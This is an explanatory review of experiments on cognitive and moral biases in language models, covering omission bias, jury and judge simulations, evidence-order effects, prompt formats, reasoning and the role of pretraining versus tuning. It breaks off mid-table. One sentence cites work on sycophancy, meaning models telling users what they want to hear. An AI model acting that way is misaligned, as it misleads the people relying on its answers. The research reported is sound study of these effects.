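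The models were more altruistic than people in the first kind of dilemma. In the second kind, they showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by failing to act. Cheung and colleagues found the same in a second, preregistered study with 490 people. This result counts as "exaggerated" among the four possible results.

In the second study, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a tendency that people did not show. Rewording a question could therefore change a model's advice even when the physical act was the same.

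A case from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the difference between the two biases clearer. A driver has hit a deer, which lies in the road suffering, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend will kill it only if the driver tells him to. In the other, he will kill it unless the driver stops him. Inaction leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so a respondent who recommends inaction in both can't simply be choosing the outcome they prefer. The last two columns below show how two imaginary respondents would answer, one who always favours inaction and one who always says "no".

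| Situation | Question | Favours inaction | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend is waiting | Should the driver tell him to do it? | no | no |
| Friend is waiting | Should the driver stay silent? | yes | no |
| Friend is about to act | Should the driver stop him? | no | no |
| Friend is about to act | Should the driver stay silent? | yes | no |

The two respondents answer differently only when asked about staying silent. The one who always says "no" gives contradictory advice, because the driver can't both keep quiet and not keep quiet.

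PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that Cheung and colleagues saw these patterns across models, types of dilemma and ways of prompting. A grading model with a tendency to say "no" would be too harsh when asked whether an answer is acceptable and too lenient when asked whether the same answer contains a serious error.

Cheung and colleagues had only 13 paired vignettes, so Lee and colleagues built a larger test. They took 680 ambiguous moral scenarios from an existing collection and had a model rewrite each one as a pair like the two deer versions. They had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of these philosophers consistently chose opposite outcomes. Eight models, with no assigned role, then answered "yes" or "no" to each version. The table gives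 percentages for five of them. The last column is calculated from the others, since every consistent pair contains exactly one "no".

| Model | Inaction in both | Action in both | Same outcome in both | Answers that were "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55 | 1 | 44 | 77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 | 2 | 53 | 71 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17 | 1 | 82 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11 | 5 | 84 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 23 | 71 | 42 |

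Lee and colleagues count the first column as omission bias, but inaction was the "no" answer in every pair. They asked only the first and third of the four questions about the deer, and on those two a preference for inaction and a habit of saying "no" produce the same answers. Given Cheung and colleagues' finding, that is a serious gap. Gemma-3-12B answered "no" 77 per cent of the time. A program that ignored the scenarios and said "no" at random with that frequency would choose inaction in both versions for 0.77² = 59 per cent of pairs, close to Gemma's actual 55 per cent. At Llama-3.1-70B's rate of 53 per cent, the program would do so for 28 per cent of pairs. Llama did so for 11 per cent, so its answers depended much more on what the scenario described than Gemma's did.

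The figures also come from scenarios selected to bring out the effect. On average, the eight models chose inaction in both versions of about 30 per cent of the 218 selected pairs, compared with 17 per cent of a random draw from all 657 valid pairs. Lee and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that their selection works, but it also means that the higher figure overstates how common the pattern is in ambiguous dilemmas generally. They tested no people, so these data can't show which models exaggerate the human bias.

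Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work on models' moral preferences and found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter the responses. They conclude that the earlier claims do not stand. Their criticism weighs against any claim about a model's moral views that rests on a single question format. It doesn't automatically extend to Cheung and colleagues, who deliberately varied the wording and compared the results with people's.

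### Jurors and judges

In a mock-jury replication by Sun and colleagues (2025), language models convicted in 21 per cent of cases and people in 49 per cent. The models also differed from people in how they responded to a delay in reporting. The lower conviction rate, unlike the response to delay, is a difference in level, like the harsher blame that GPT-4 gave the company chairman, and isn't by itself a bias. The models may have judged the evidence weaker than people did, or judged it equally strong but applied a higher standard of proof. Asking separately for the probability of guilt could distinguish these explanations, which a verdict alone can't do.

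The response to a delayed complaint is closer to the bias experiments, because it concerns how much one detail affects the judgment. It is harder to say whether the delay should matter. Some jurors treat a late complaint as a sign that it is false. If that inference is unsound, a model that departs from the human pattern may be reasoning better.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated on GPT-4o an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran with 31 US federal judges and published in 2016. The respondent decides a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case has four versions, which vary in whether the defendant is sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision follows precedent (earlier rulings on the same point of law).

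The judges' decisions depended on the defendant's character and not on precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not, and Posner and Saran could not get the model to behave like the judges by changing the prompt. Students in the same experiment had also followed precedent and disregarded sympathy.

The result therefore depends on whether GPT-4o is compared with judges or students. GPT-4o lacks the sympathy effect found in the judges, but it matches the students well, who did not show the effect either. Most of the experiments described so far used students or online volunteers as the human standard, and in this one the professionals differed from students on the effect being tested.

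The 31 judges were split across four versions, with only about eight per version, so the size of the human effect is uncertain. Collecting hundreds of decisions from a model doesn't make the human estimate more precise.

A later experiment tested GPT-5 on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. GPT complied with the law whether it was a firm rule or a flexible standard. The judges complied somewhat more often with firm rules, but the difference was not significant.

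Posner suggests that models are this strict because they learn from judicial opinions, which officially explain decisions in terms of rules and seldom mention what else moved the judge. A model trained on them would imitate the reasons that judges give in public. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Comparing a model before and after training on legal text could do so.

### Whether a missing bias is an improvement

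On one view, GPT-4o judged the war crimes appeal better than the human judges did, because the defendant's personality had no bearing on the legal question and a court that is swayed by it will treat similar cases differently. The choice-of-law results also support this view, since a judge's factual mistakes are hard to defend as good judgment.

Posner and Saran lean towards the other view. In a passage quoted by Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, they argue that judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result. They add that GPT decided much as students did, so anyone who thinks professionals judge better than students must think professionals also judge better than GPT.

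The argument from students is weaker than it looks. Experienced judges are better than students at many things, such as running a trial or knowing when a witness is evasive, but not necessarily at every part of the job, least of all at setting aside a defendant's charm. A student can also add up damages correctly without a judge's experience. The argument about departing from rules is more serious, but it needs evidence that sympathy led the judges to better results. In this experiment, sympathy made them less consistent on the same legal question, and nothing in the design shows that the outcomes were more just.

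Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that many biases are useful shortcuts that suit the situations people usually face. They give the example of framing, where most people prefer a treatment described as having a 90 per cent survival rate to one described as having a 10 per cent death rate. A doctor might choose the hopeful wording because of what the alternatives are, so a patient who responds to it is using real information. They also argue that removing a bias doesn't produce a neutral decision maker. If a self-driving car must either hit three pedestrians or swerve and hit one, neither a car that favours inaction nor one without that preference is neutral, so somebody has to decide which behaviour is right.

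Dentella and colleagues' argument fits some biases better than others. It fits omission bias well, because many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Someone with that view could consistently advise inaction in both versions of a dilemma, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not make either action or inaction morally superior. Calling the pattern a bias assumes that only outcomes matter. The argument does not defend the "no" tendency, because no moral theory recommends changing the advice when the question is reversed but the situation, options and consequences stay the same.

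Sympathy for a defendant falls somewhere in between. It is out of place when an appeal court rules on a point of law, but legitimate in many courts at sentencing, where a defendant's character and history may count. A follow-up experiment could give the model the same two defendants and ask for a sentence. If sympathy affected the model's sentencing but not its appeal decisions, the model would be distinguishing between the two questions. If sympathy affected neither, its appeal decisions would look more like insensitivity than judgment. The explanations in its written opinions wouldn't show which it was, because, as Posner points out, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision.

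GPT-4o responded to precedent, the detail that ought to have mattered, which makes it more likely that it read the case and disregarded the defendant's character. There was no comparable evidence for GPT-4.1-mini's digital twins in the heart operation experiment.

In the following table, "same direction" means that the models showed the same bias as people, but the evidence doesn't show whether it was as strong.

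| Item | Human pattern | Model pattern | Models and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing, certainty effect, overweighting | present | same direction | GPT-3, 2022 |
| Reflection and isolation effects | present | absent | GPT-3, 2022 |
| Invented coin tosses | too many switches | same direction | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2023 |
| Linda problem and rewritten versions | conjunction error | same direction, except GPT-3.5 on the inventory version | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2023 |
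| Patterns of bus stops | estimates fall as stops increase | absent | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2023 |
| Framing, anchoring, halo effect | present | same direction on average | 20 models, 2024 |
| Status-quo bias, disposition effect | present | reversed on average | 20 models, 2024 |
| Omission bias in moral dilemmas | present | exaggerated | several models, 2025 |
| Answering "no" whatever the wording | not present | present, except in GPT-4o | several models, 2025 |
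| Mock-jury verdicts | 49% convict | 21% convict (a difference in level) | several models, 2025 |
| Sympathetic defendant on appeal | sways judges, not students | absent | GPT-4o, 2025 |
| Precedent on appeal | sways students, not judges | strong effect, as in students | GPT-4o, 2025 |
| Choice of law | judges inconsistent, with some errors | consistent, without errors | GPT-5, 2026 |

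## How prompts and reasoning change the result

In Jhang's hindsight experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol shifted heavily towards the outcome, but a single instruction to set the outcome aside removed the shift. A measured bias therefore depends partly on the prompt, and rewording the prompt is the easiest way to try to reduce it. The table shows four such changes to the heart operation vignette, in the version where the patient dies.

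| Change | Example | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warn about the bias | "People often judge decisions by their results." | Give the model a reason to correct its rating, but not the size of the correction |
| Tell the model to ignore a fact | "Disregard the patient's death." | Settle whether the death should count, though the model still reads about it |
| Ask for reasoning first | "Weigh the risks and benefits, then rate the decision." | Leave room for a calculation, which the death may also influence |
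| Change the answer format | "Give five ratings, each with a weight." | Alter how the model reports its judgment, and perhaps the judgment itself |

### Ignoring a fact and never reading it

An instruction to ignore the death leaves the death in the prompt, and every token the model generates depends on the whole prompt. The rating comes from

P(rating | case, outcome, instruction)

If the researcher leaves the outcome out, it comes from

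P(rating | case)

Telling a model to ignore the outcome is equivalent to omitting it only if the instruction exactly cancels the outcome's influence. To do this, the model must in effect work out what it would have answered without the outcome. It may correct too little or too much, and the researcher can't tell which without also running the version that omits the outcome.

Withholding the outcome avoids relying on the model to ignore it. This usually requires a second reviewer when people do the evaluating, since the first has heard how the case ended, but a model needs only a new conversation. However, the outcome of a real event may be in the model's training data, or the model may infer the outcome from other details in the record. Withholding also discards evidence when the outcome reveals something about the decision, as in the hospital review with an incomplete record.

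Jhang cites work by Christian and Mazor (2026) on discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) that distinguishes telling a model to ignore information from preventing its access to that information. Jhang also cites Lou and Sun (2026), who found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the anchor. Such an instruction worked well in the hindsight experiment, but it can't be relied on for every bias.

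### The order of the evidence

Some irrelevant features of a prompt can't be withheld, such as the order of the evidence, which can affect the verdict. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with simplified versions of six real criminal cases from Polish courts. The models read the charges, then one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, in either order, and rated the defendant from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half the trials, they also gave a provisional rating after the first passage.

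The same evidence should lead to the same verdict, whatever its order. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, the incriminating passage multiplies them by 4, and the exonerating passage halves them. The result is 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent probability of guilt, in either order. The order in this experiment was random, so the final passage deserved no extra weight, though it may in ordinary reading, where people often save their strongest point for last.

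Bessis and colleagues ran 720 trials per model with each prompt and compared the results with those of an earlier study by Wojciechowski and colleagues (2025). In that study, 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople, rated the same cases. The table gives the average final ratings.

| Respondents | Ratings given | Exonerating passage last | Incriminating passage last | Difference |
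|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | final only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | provisional and final | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | final only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | provisional and final | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | final only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | provisional and final | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

People and both models gave more weight to whatever came last. Averaged over the two procedures, the order moved ratings by about 1.3 points for people, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. The test statistic for people implies an interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.7 points, so GPT-4o reproduced the human effect, while GPT-5.2 showed a weaker one. The F statistics, 425 for GPT-4o and 54 for people, differ far more than the rating shifts do, mainly because GPT-4o's ratings of a given case varied much less.

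Asking for a provisional rating between the two passages made their order matter more for people and for both models. People's final ratings moved further towards the passage they had just read, falling by 0.54 points when it was exonerating and rising by 0.39 when it was incriminating. GPT-4o's final ratings rose in both cases, by 0.70 after the exonerating passage and 1.27 after the incriminating one. Bessis and colleagues call this rise a "measurement bias", which people did not show. GPT-4o may have anchored on its own first number, or any extra question might have had the same effect. Asking a neutral question between the passages instead would help distinguish these explanations.

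Bessis and colleagues then replaced the standard opening instruction, "You are a helpful assistant", with three alternatives based on OpenAI's prompting advice. One cast the model as an impartial legal expert, another told it to take its time and reason carefully, and the last also told it to be ready to justify its rating from the details of the case. As described, none of them names the bias, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of an explicit warning about it.

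Telling the models to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth, but did not reliably change GPT-5.2's. Asking them to prepare a justification increased GPT-5.2's order effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it, but did not reliably change GPT-4o's. Giving them the role of a legal expert did not reliably change the order effect in either model. No prompt removed the order effect, and none reduced the rise that followed a provisional rating in GPT-4o. In GPT-5.2, the expert role and the justification request both increased the effect of the provisional rating.

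These results are limited evidence about reasoning because the models had to reply with only a number, so GPT-4o could not write out the careful reasoning that the prompt requested. Bessis and colleagues deliberately left out written reasoning because it could act as another provisional judgment. All the trials also used the same six cases, so the precision of the results applies only to those cases. Still, the experiment shows that commonly recommended prompt wording can leave a bias in place or make it worse.

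### One estimate or five

Jhang changed the answer format instead. In the hindsight experiment and four others, Jhang compared a single estimate with the weighted average of five. One prompt described Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, and asked how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2 per cent when asked for one estimate. When asked for five, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent, with most of the weight on 1 and 2, for an average of 1.925 per cent.

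The anchoring experiment used 50 factual questions with numerical answers. Before answering, the model read a number that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. Some prompts attributed the number to a random generator and others to a reliable source. Jhang measured anchoring as

A = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

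The index is 0 if the number in the prompt has no effect and 1 if the estimates are proportionally as far apart as the numbers. For a true value of 100, the prompt contains either 150 or about 67. Estimates of 110 with the higher number and 100 with the lower one would give an index of 0.12.

When the anchors were random numbers and the prompt asked for one estimate, Qwen3-8B had an anchoring index of 0.95, meaning its answers moved almost as much as the anchors did. Asking for five estimates lowered its index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. Jhang reports these figures as descriptive, not as confirmed effects. GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini configurations answered too many of the questions correctly for a fair test of anchoring.

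In the base-rate experiment, the models had to combine the frequency of a condition with the accuracy of a test. If 10 per cent of people have the condition, and the test detects 90 per cent of cases but also flags 10 per cent of healthy people, someone who tests positive has a 50 per cent chance of having it. Jhang varied the frequency and checked whether the answers changed as much as Bayes' rule requires. The models' answers were already so close to correct that the five-estimate format could improve them very little. It increased the average error by about 1 point in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 in Qwen3-8B, and reduced it slightly in GPT-6.1 Sol.

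The conjunction experiment, like the Linda problem, compared the probability of two things together with the probability of one of them alone. The result depended on whether the model saw the related statements together. The average probability of the combination minus that of the single event was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when the model rated the statements in separate conversations than when it rated them all at once. Jhang confirmed this effect in four configurations, though each difference was below the 5-point threshold. None of the planned comparisons between one and five estimates confirmed an effect.

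None did in the experiment on defaults and the status quo either. But in gpt-oss-120b and both Gemini configurations, five estimates weakened the influence of an informed adviser's recommendation, even though such a recommendation is a good reason to change one's mind. A format that makes a model less responsive in general can therefore seem to cure bias while also weakening the model's response to relevant evidence.

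Some of the 11 effects that Jhang confirmed across the five experiments concerned the wording or arrangement of the questions rather than the number of estimates. The only effect clearly above its threshold came from the hindsight experiment, where five estimates made gpt-oss-120b's answers worse.

Averaging several guesses can help people because the errors partly cancel. A model that writes five estimates in one reply produces each one after reading those before it, so their errors are likely to be similar. If each estimate has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a simple average of five is

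(σ² / 5) × (1 + 4ρ)

Averaging five estimates with independent errors reduces the variance to a fifth of that of a single estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is still 92 per cent of the original, so averaging barely helps. Averaging also does not remove an error that all the estimates share. If an anchor raises all five by 10 points, it raises their average by 10 points too.

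In a later preregistered experiment, Jhang tested which part of the format makes answers worse. Four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-26B, solved probability problems and framing problems with known answers. The framing problems described the same facts as successes or as failures. The table gives the average errors, and the average gap between answers to the two descriptions, in percentage points.

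| Answer format | Error on probability problems | Error on framing problems | Gap between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic first, then an estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights increased all three measures by between 2 and 4 points. This increase came almost entirely from changes in the models' estimates. When Jhang recalculated the averages from the same replies without using the weights, the results changed by less than 0.1 points.

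Working through the arithmetic was the only format that was best for both tasks. Having the model give several estimates nearly eliminated the framing effect but increased the error on probability problems. The improvement on framing with weighted estimates came largely from Gemma, and Jhang's estimate of that improvement becomes uncertain when one model is left out.

### Reasoning before the answer

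Writing out the arithmetic worked because these problems have a calculable answer, but even on such problems, steps that suit one calculation can mislead a model on another. In an exploratory experiment with a different set of problems, Jhang had models write a starting figure, the shift due to the evidence and a final estimate. Compared with a single direct estimate, this reduced the error of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 on framing problems from 14.9 to 10.2 points, but increased GPT-4o-mini's from 13.7 to 28.5.

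The evidence for reasoning is stronger for LLM judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. The models chose the better of two answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known winner. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 10.5 points and used less than twice the computation. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation.

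Jayarao and colleagues then added irrelevant or misleading cues for the same model and recorded how often its verdict stayed the same.

| What changed | Consistent without reasoning (%) | Consistent with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Stated author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |
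| Stated social group of an author | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant personal detail | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Reasoning improved every average, and the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers fell from 16.6 to 8.7 per cent. But one verdict in six still changed when the worse answer was made longer. The results also varied by task. On the harder chat questions, naming the author changed verdicts slightly more often with reasoning than without it.

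Consistency is an imperfect measure of bias. The judges ran at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7, so a verdict on a close pair could change even if the prompt stayed the same. Reasoning made the model much better at identifying the right answer, which probably left fewer pairs close enough for the verdict to change by chance. The scores also count any change of verdict, whether it followed the cue or went against it. Running each original prompt twice and recording the direction of each change would show how much of the improvement came from reduced bias.

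Reasoning did not always help most. On safety questions, a written rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.2 to 95.3 per cent, while reasoning raised it only to 87.7. The rubric defined what counts as a proper refusal, which a model may not be able to work out by reasoning for longer.

Reasoning can also strengthen an irrelevant influence. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) studied how induced emotions affect models' judgments. In one task, models read short cases of negligence or wrongdoing, such as a car salesman who hides a defect that later costs the buyer $1,000. They rated from 1 to 5 how much the person deserved blame and how severe the punishment should be. People judge such cases more harshly when they are angry about something unrelated.

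Tak and colleagues induced anger in two ways. They either told the model to pretend to be angry, or altered its internal calculations by adding a vector associated with angry text:

h′ = h + β × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is the anger vector, ‖v‖ is its length and β sets the strength. When the vector was applied and reasoning was on, models tended to assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment, as angry people do. With reasoning off, the effect was weaker in some models, absent in others and sometimes reversed.

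The vector is a better test than telling the model to pretend to be angry. A model told to pretend may reason that an angry person would punish severely and answer accordingly, which is good role play rather than bias. With the vector there is no such instruction, so the harsher ratings are harder to explain as the model doing what it was told. But the effect varied considerably between models, and because every case ended in harm, the experiment can't show whether reasoning reduces outcome bias.

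The same models became more rational in other respects when they reasoned. Tak and colleagues checked whether the models' choices followed four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). Models with reasoning followed the axioms more often. A gamble's average payoff also affected their choices more strongly, whereas it often had almost no effect on models without reasoning. Some departures from rational choice remained. People usually demand more to sell an object they own than they would pay to buy it, but Qwen3-4B with reasoning on did the reverse, selling for $5.17 on average and buying for $7.89.

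Reasoning therefore doesn't always remove bias. It helps most when the correct answer follows from a calculation or a clear rule, which the model can apply as it reasons. No such rule settles how much blame someone deserves, and a model that starts with a distorted view of the case can produce arguments for that view as it reasons. Tak and colleagues similarly suggest that reasoning lets a model rationalize the emotion. This would explain why reasoning improves choices between gambles but makes angry models more punitive, though the experiments don't establish it.

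Even for anchoring alone, the evidence is mixed. Jhang's review includes two studies in which reasoning models anchored less than others, but also Lou and Sun's finding that stronger GPT models still anchored when prompted to reason step by step. For hindsight bias, the closest comparison is between the two reasoning settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the prompt didn't say to set the outcome aside, only the low-reasoning setting rated the outcome as more foreseeable. More reasoning thus appears to have removed the shift in that model, on a question that asked only for a probability. It may not help in the same way when a model rates a decision or assigns blame, so withholding the outcome is still safer where the task allows it.

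## How model size, training and generation change the result

In the Polish criminal cases, the order of the evidence affected GPT-5.2 much less than GPT-4o. This might suggest that bias declines as models improve, which can mean that they are larger, have had more training after pretraining, or are just newer products. Researchers often call all three differences "scale", but each comparison supports a different conclusion about what caused the change in bias.

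| Comparison | Example | What stays the same | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller | Flan-T5 with 11 billion and 3 billion parameters | training data and method, if the developer kept them | the effect of size |
| Tuned and untuned | Mistral-7B before and after instruction tuning | size and pretraining | the effect of the later training as a whole |
| Newer and older | GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o | little except the developer | which product is less biased, but not why |

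Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Size comparisons between commercial models are weaker than they appear in the table, because the small and large versions may also differ in training. Tuned and untuned models are hard to test in the same way, since an untuned model tends to continue a question instead of answering it. A newer model may also have been trained on the published test.

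### Errors that grew and then vanished

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, on 150 newly written problems that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. One problem describes a colony of bats that doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and asks when the cave was half full. The right answer is 59 days, but people tend to say 30. A group of 455 people answered a sample of the same problems.

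| Respondent | Quick wrong answer (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-babbage | under 5 | 15 |
| GPT-3-curie | 21 | 15 |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80 | 5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15 | 59 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0 | 96 |
| People | 55 | 38 |

The smallest models seldom made the error people make because they usually failed to interpret the question. GPT-1 answered one problem with "a lot". Nearly all the correct answers from babbage and curie were on one type of problem, which can be solved by repeating the most frequent number in the prompt. Larger GPT-3 models interpreted the problems well enough to be misled by them, and the largest made the error more often than people did.

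Size probably doesn't explain why the error then disappeared. OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by tuning davinci-003 for chat, so the two are likely similar in size. The chat models also wrote out their reasoning, but that can't fully explain the change. When the prompt asked for the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95 to 88 per cent.

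Another possibility is that the chat models had been trained on similar problems. When Hagendorff and colleagues put seven solved examples in the prompt, Davinci-003's accuracy on problems like the bat cave rose from 12 to 92 per cent. But such training is less likely to explain the results of a second test, which used 50 varied questions containing a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). Davinci-003 missed the false assumption 72 per cent of the time, while ChatGPT-4 identified it 88 per cent of the time.

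### What tuning brings out

The change from davinci-003 to ChatGPT suggests that tuning removes errors, but other biases became stronger with tuning. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared untuned and tuned models on three biases:

- The certainty effect. People tend to take a sure $3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four.
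- The decoy effect. Adding a product that is worse than one of two others in every respect draws people towards the product that beats it.
- Belief bias. People judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Many accept "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent. So some diamonds are transparent", although the conclusion doesn't follow.

The bias score is the share of answers that favour a target option when the trigger is present, minus the share when it is absent. A positive score means the trigger shifts the model's answers in the same direction as it shifts people's.

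| Bias | GPT-3, then davinci-003 | T5, then Flan-T5 | Mistral, then Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.17 | 0.03, 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00, 0.21 | −0.03, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04, 0.65 | 0.03, 0.39 | 0.05, 0.31 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper product | −0.17, 0.08 | −0.15, 0.20 | −0.05, −0.03 |
| Decoy favouring the dearer product | −0.15, −0.02 | 0.02, −0.18 | 0.03, 0.24 |

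Fourteen of the 15 scores rose after tuning, though not all the increases were significant. The exception was Flan-T5's score on the decoy test. The model already chose the more expensive product almost every time, so a decoy could hardly increase that share. Model size had a less consistent effect. The larger of two Flan-T5 models scored higher on three of the five measures and lower on the other two.

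Some untuned models may be biased despite their low scores. In the decoy test, untuned GPT-3 chose the last product on the list nearly every time, whatever the products were. Itzhak and colleagues also didn't have the untuned models write answers, but calculated which of a set of possible answers was most likely to come next. When they added a few unrelated examples to show the format, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, untuned Mistral's score on the certainty test rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned model's. The other untuned models' scores stayed low. In Mistral, at least, pretraining may already have created a bias that tuning made visible.

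### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this idea by exchanging the tuning data of two models.

1. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two open models whose tuned versions lean in opposite directions on two biases. Tuned OLMo scores −0.13 on the certainty effect and −0.32 on belief bias with valid arguments, while tuned T5 scores 0.17 and 0.50.
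2. They tuned each pretrained model again on its usual data. For OLMo this was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and for T5 it was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They did this three times per model with different random seeds, which alter the order of the examples and some starting values, to see how much the scores vary by chance.
3. They then tuned OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again three times each, for a total of 12 tuned models.
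4. They tested every model for 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, and treated the 32 scores as that model's profile.
5. They checked whether profiles were more alike among models with the same pretraining or among models with the same tuning data.

For the two biases on which the models disagree, the two explanations predict different signs after the swap:

| Pretrained model | Tuning data | If the bias comes from tuning data | If it comes from pretraining |
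|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | negative | negative |
| OLMo | Flan | positive | negative |
| T5 | Flan | positive | positive |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | negative | positive |

Most of the tuned models followed the last column. Across all 32 biases, Itzhak and colleagues measured how well the models formed groups with the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score compares each model's average distance to the profiles in its own group with its average distance to those in the other group. A score of 1 would mean perfectly separate groups. Grouping models by pretraining gave an average score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by tuning data and 0.014 for random groups.

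Pretraining mattered more than the choice of tuning data, as Itzhak and colleagues conclude, but the pretraining groups still overlapped heavily. The average distance between two profiles was 1.18 within a pretraining group, only about 11 per cent less than the 1.33 between groups.

OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here includes every difference between the two models before tuning. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, which may have limited how much tuning could change the models. But they found the same grouping in six publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral whose developers had tuned all the weights.

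The random seed also mattered, as some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Even when averaged over three seeds, the scores correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the original tuned models. A difference between two commercial releases on a single bias may therefore be partly due to randomness in training.

The two studies are compatible. The crossed experiment compares tuned models only with one another, so it can't show whether tuning strengthens bias overall. Itzhak and colleagues also compared OLMo and T5 with their untuned versions, but on only three measures. Tuning raised all three scores in T5, while in OLMo it raised one and pushed the other two below zero. Together the studies suggest that tuning makes biases stronger or more visible, though not always in the human direction. They also suggest that the pretrained model has more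 influence than the tuning data on which biases appear.

### When developers' own training changes the direction

Developers usually do more than instruction tuning, and their full post-training can reverse a measured tendency. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, described 60 situations, such as someone taking an exam, and asked models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100 per cent. Their score is

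skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The skew equals the sum of the two answers minus 100, so swapping the answers doesn't change it. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimism, but a model that gives success 70 per cent and failure 50 scores 20, and so does a more pessimistic model that gives success 50 and failure 70. A positive skew shows only that a model overrates whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama also calculate how far each average answer lies from 50, which helps to separate optimism from this general overrating.

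The results are still informative as a measure of consistency, with a score of zero meaning consistent. The experiment included 11 pretrained models and their chat versions, and the table shows eight of these.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Skew before post-training | Skew after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1 | −33.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama | 3 | −6.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama | 8 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
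| Llama | 70 | −3.1 | 12.2 |
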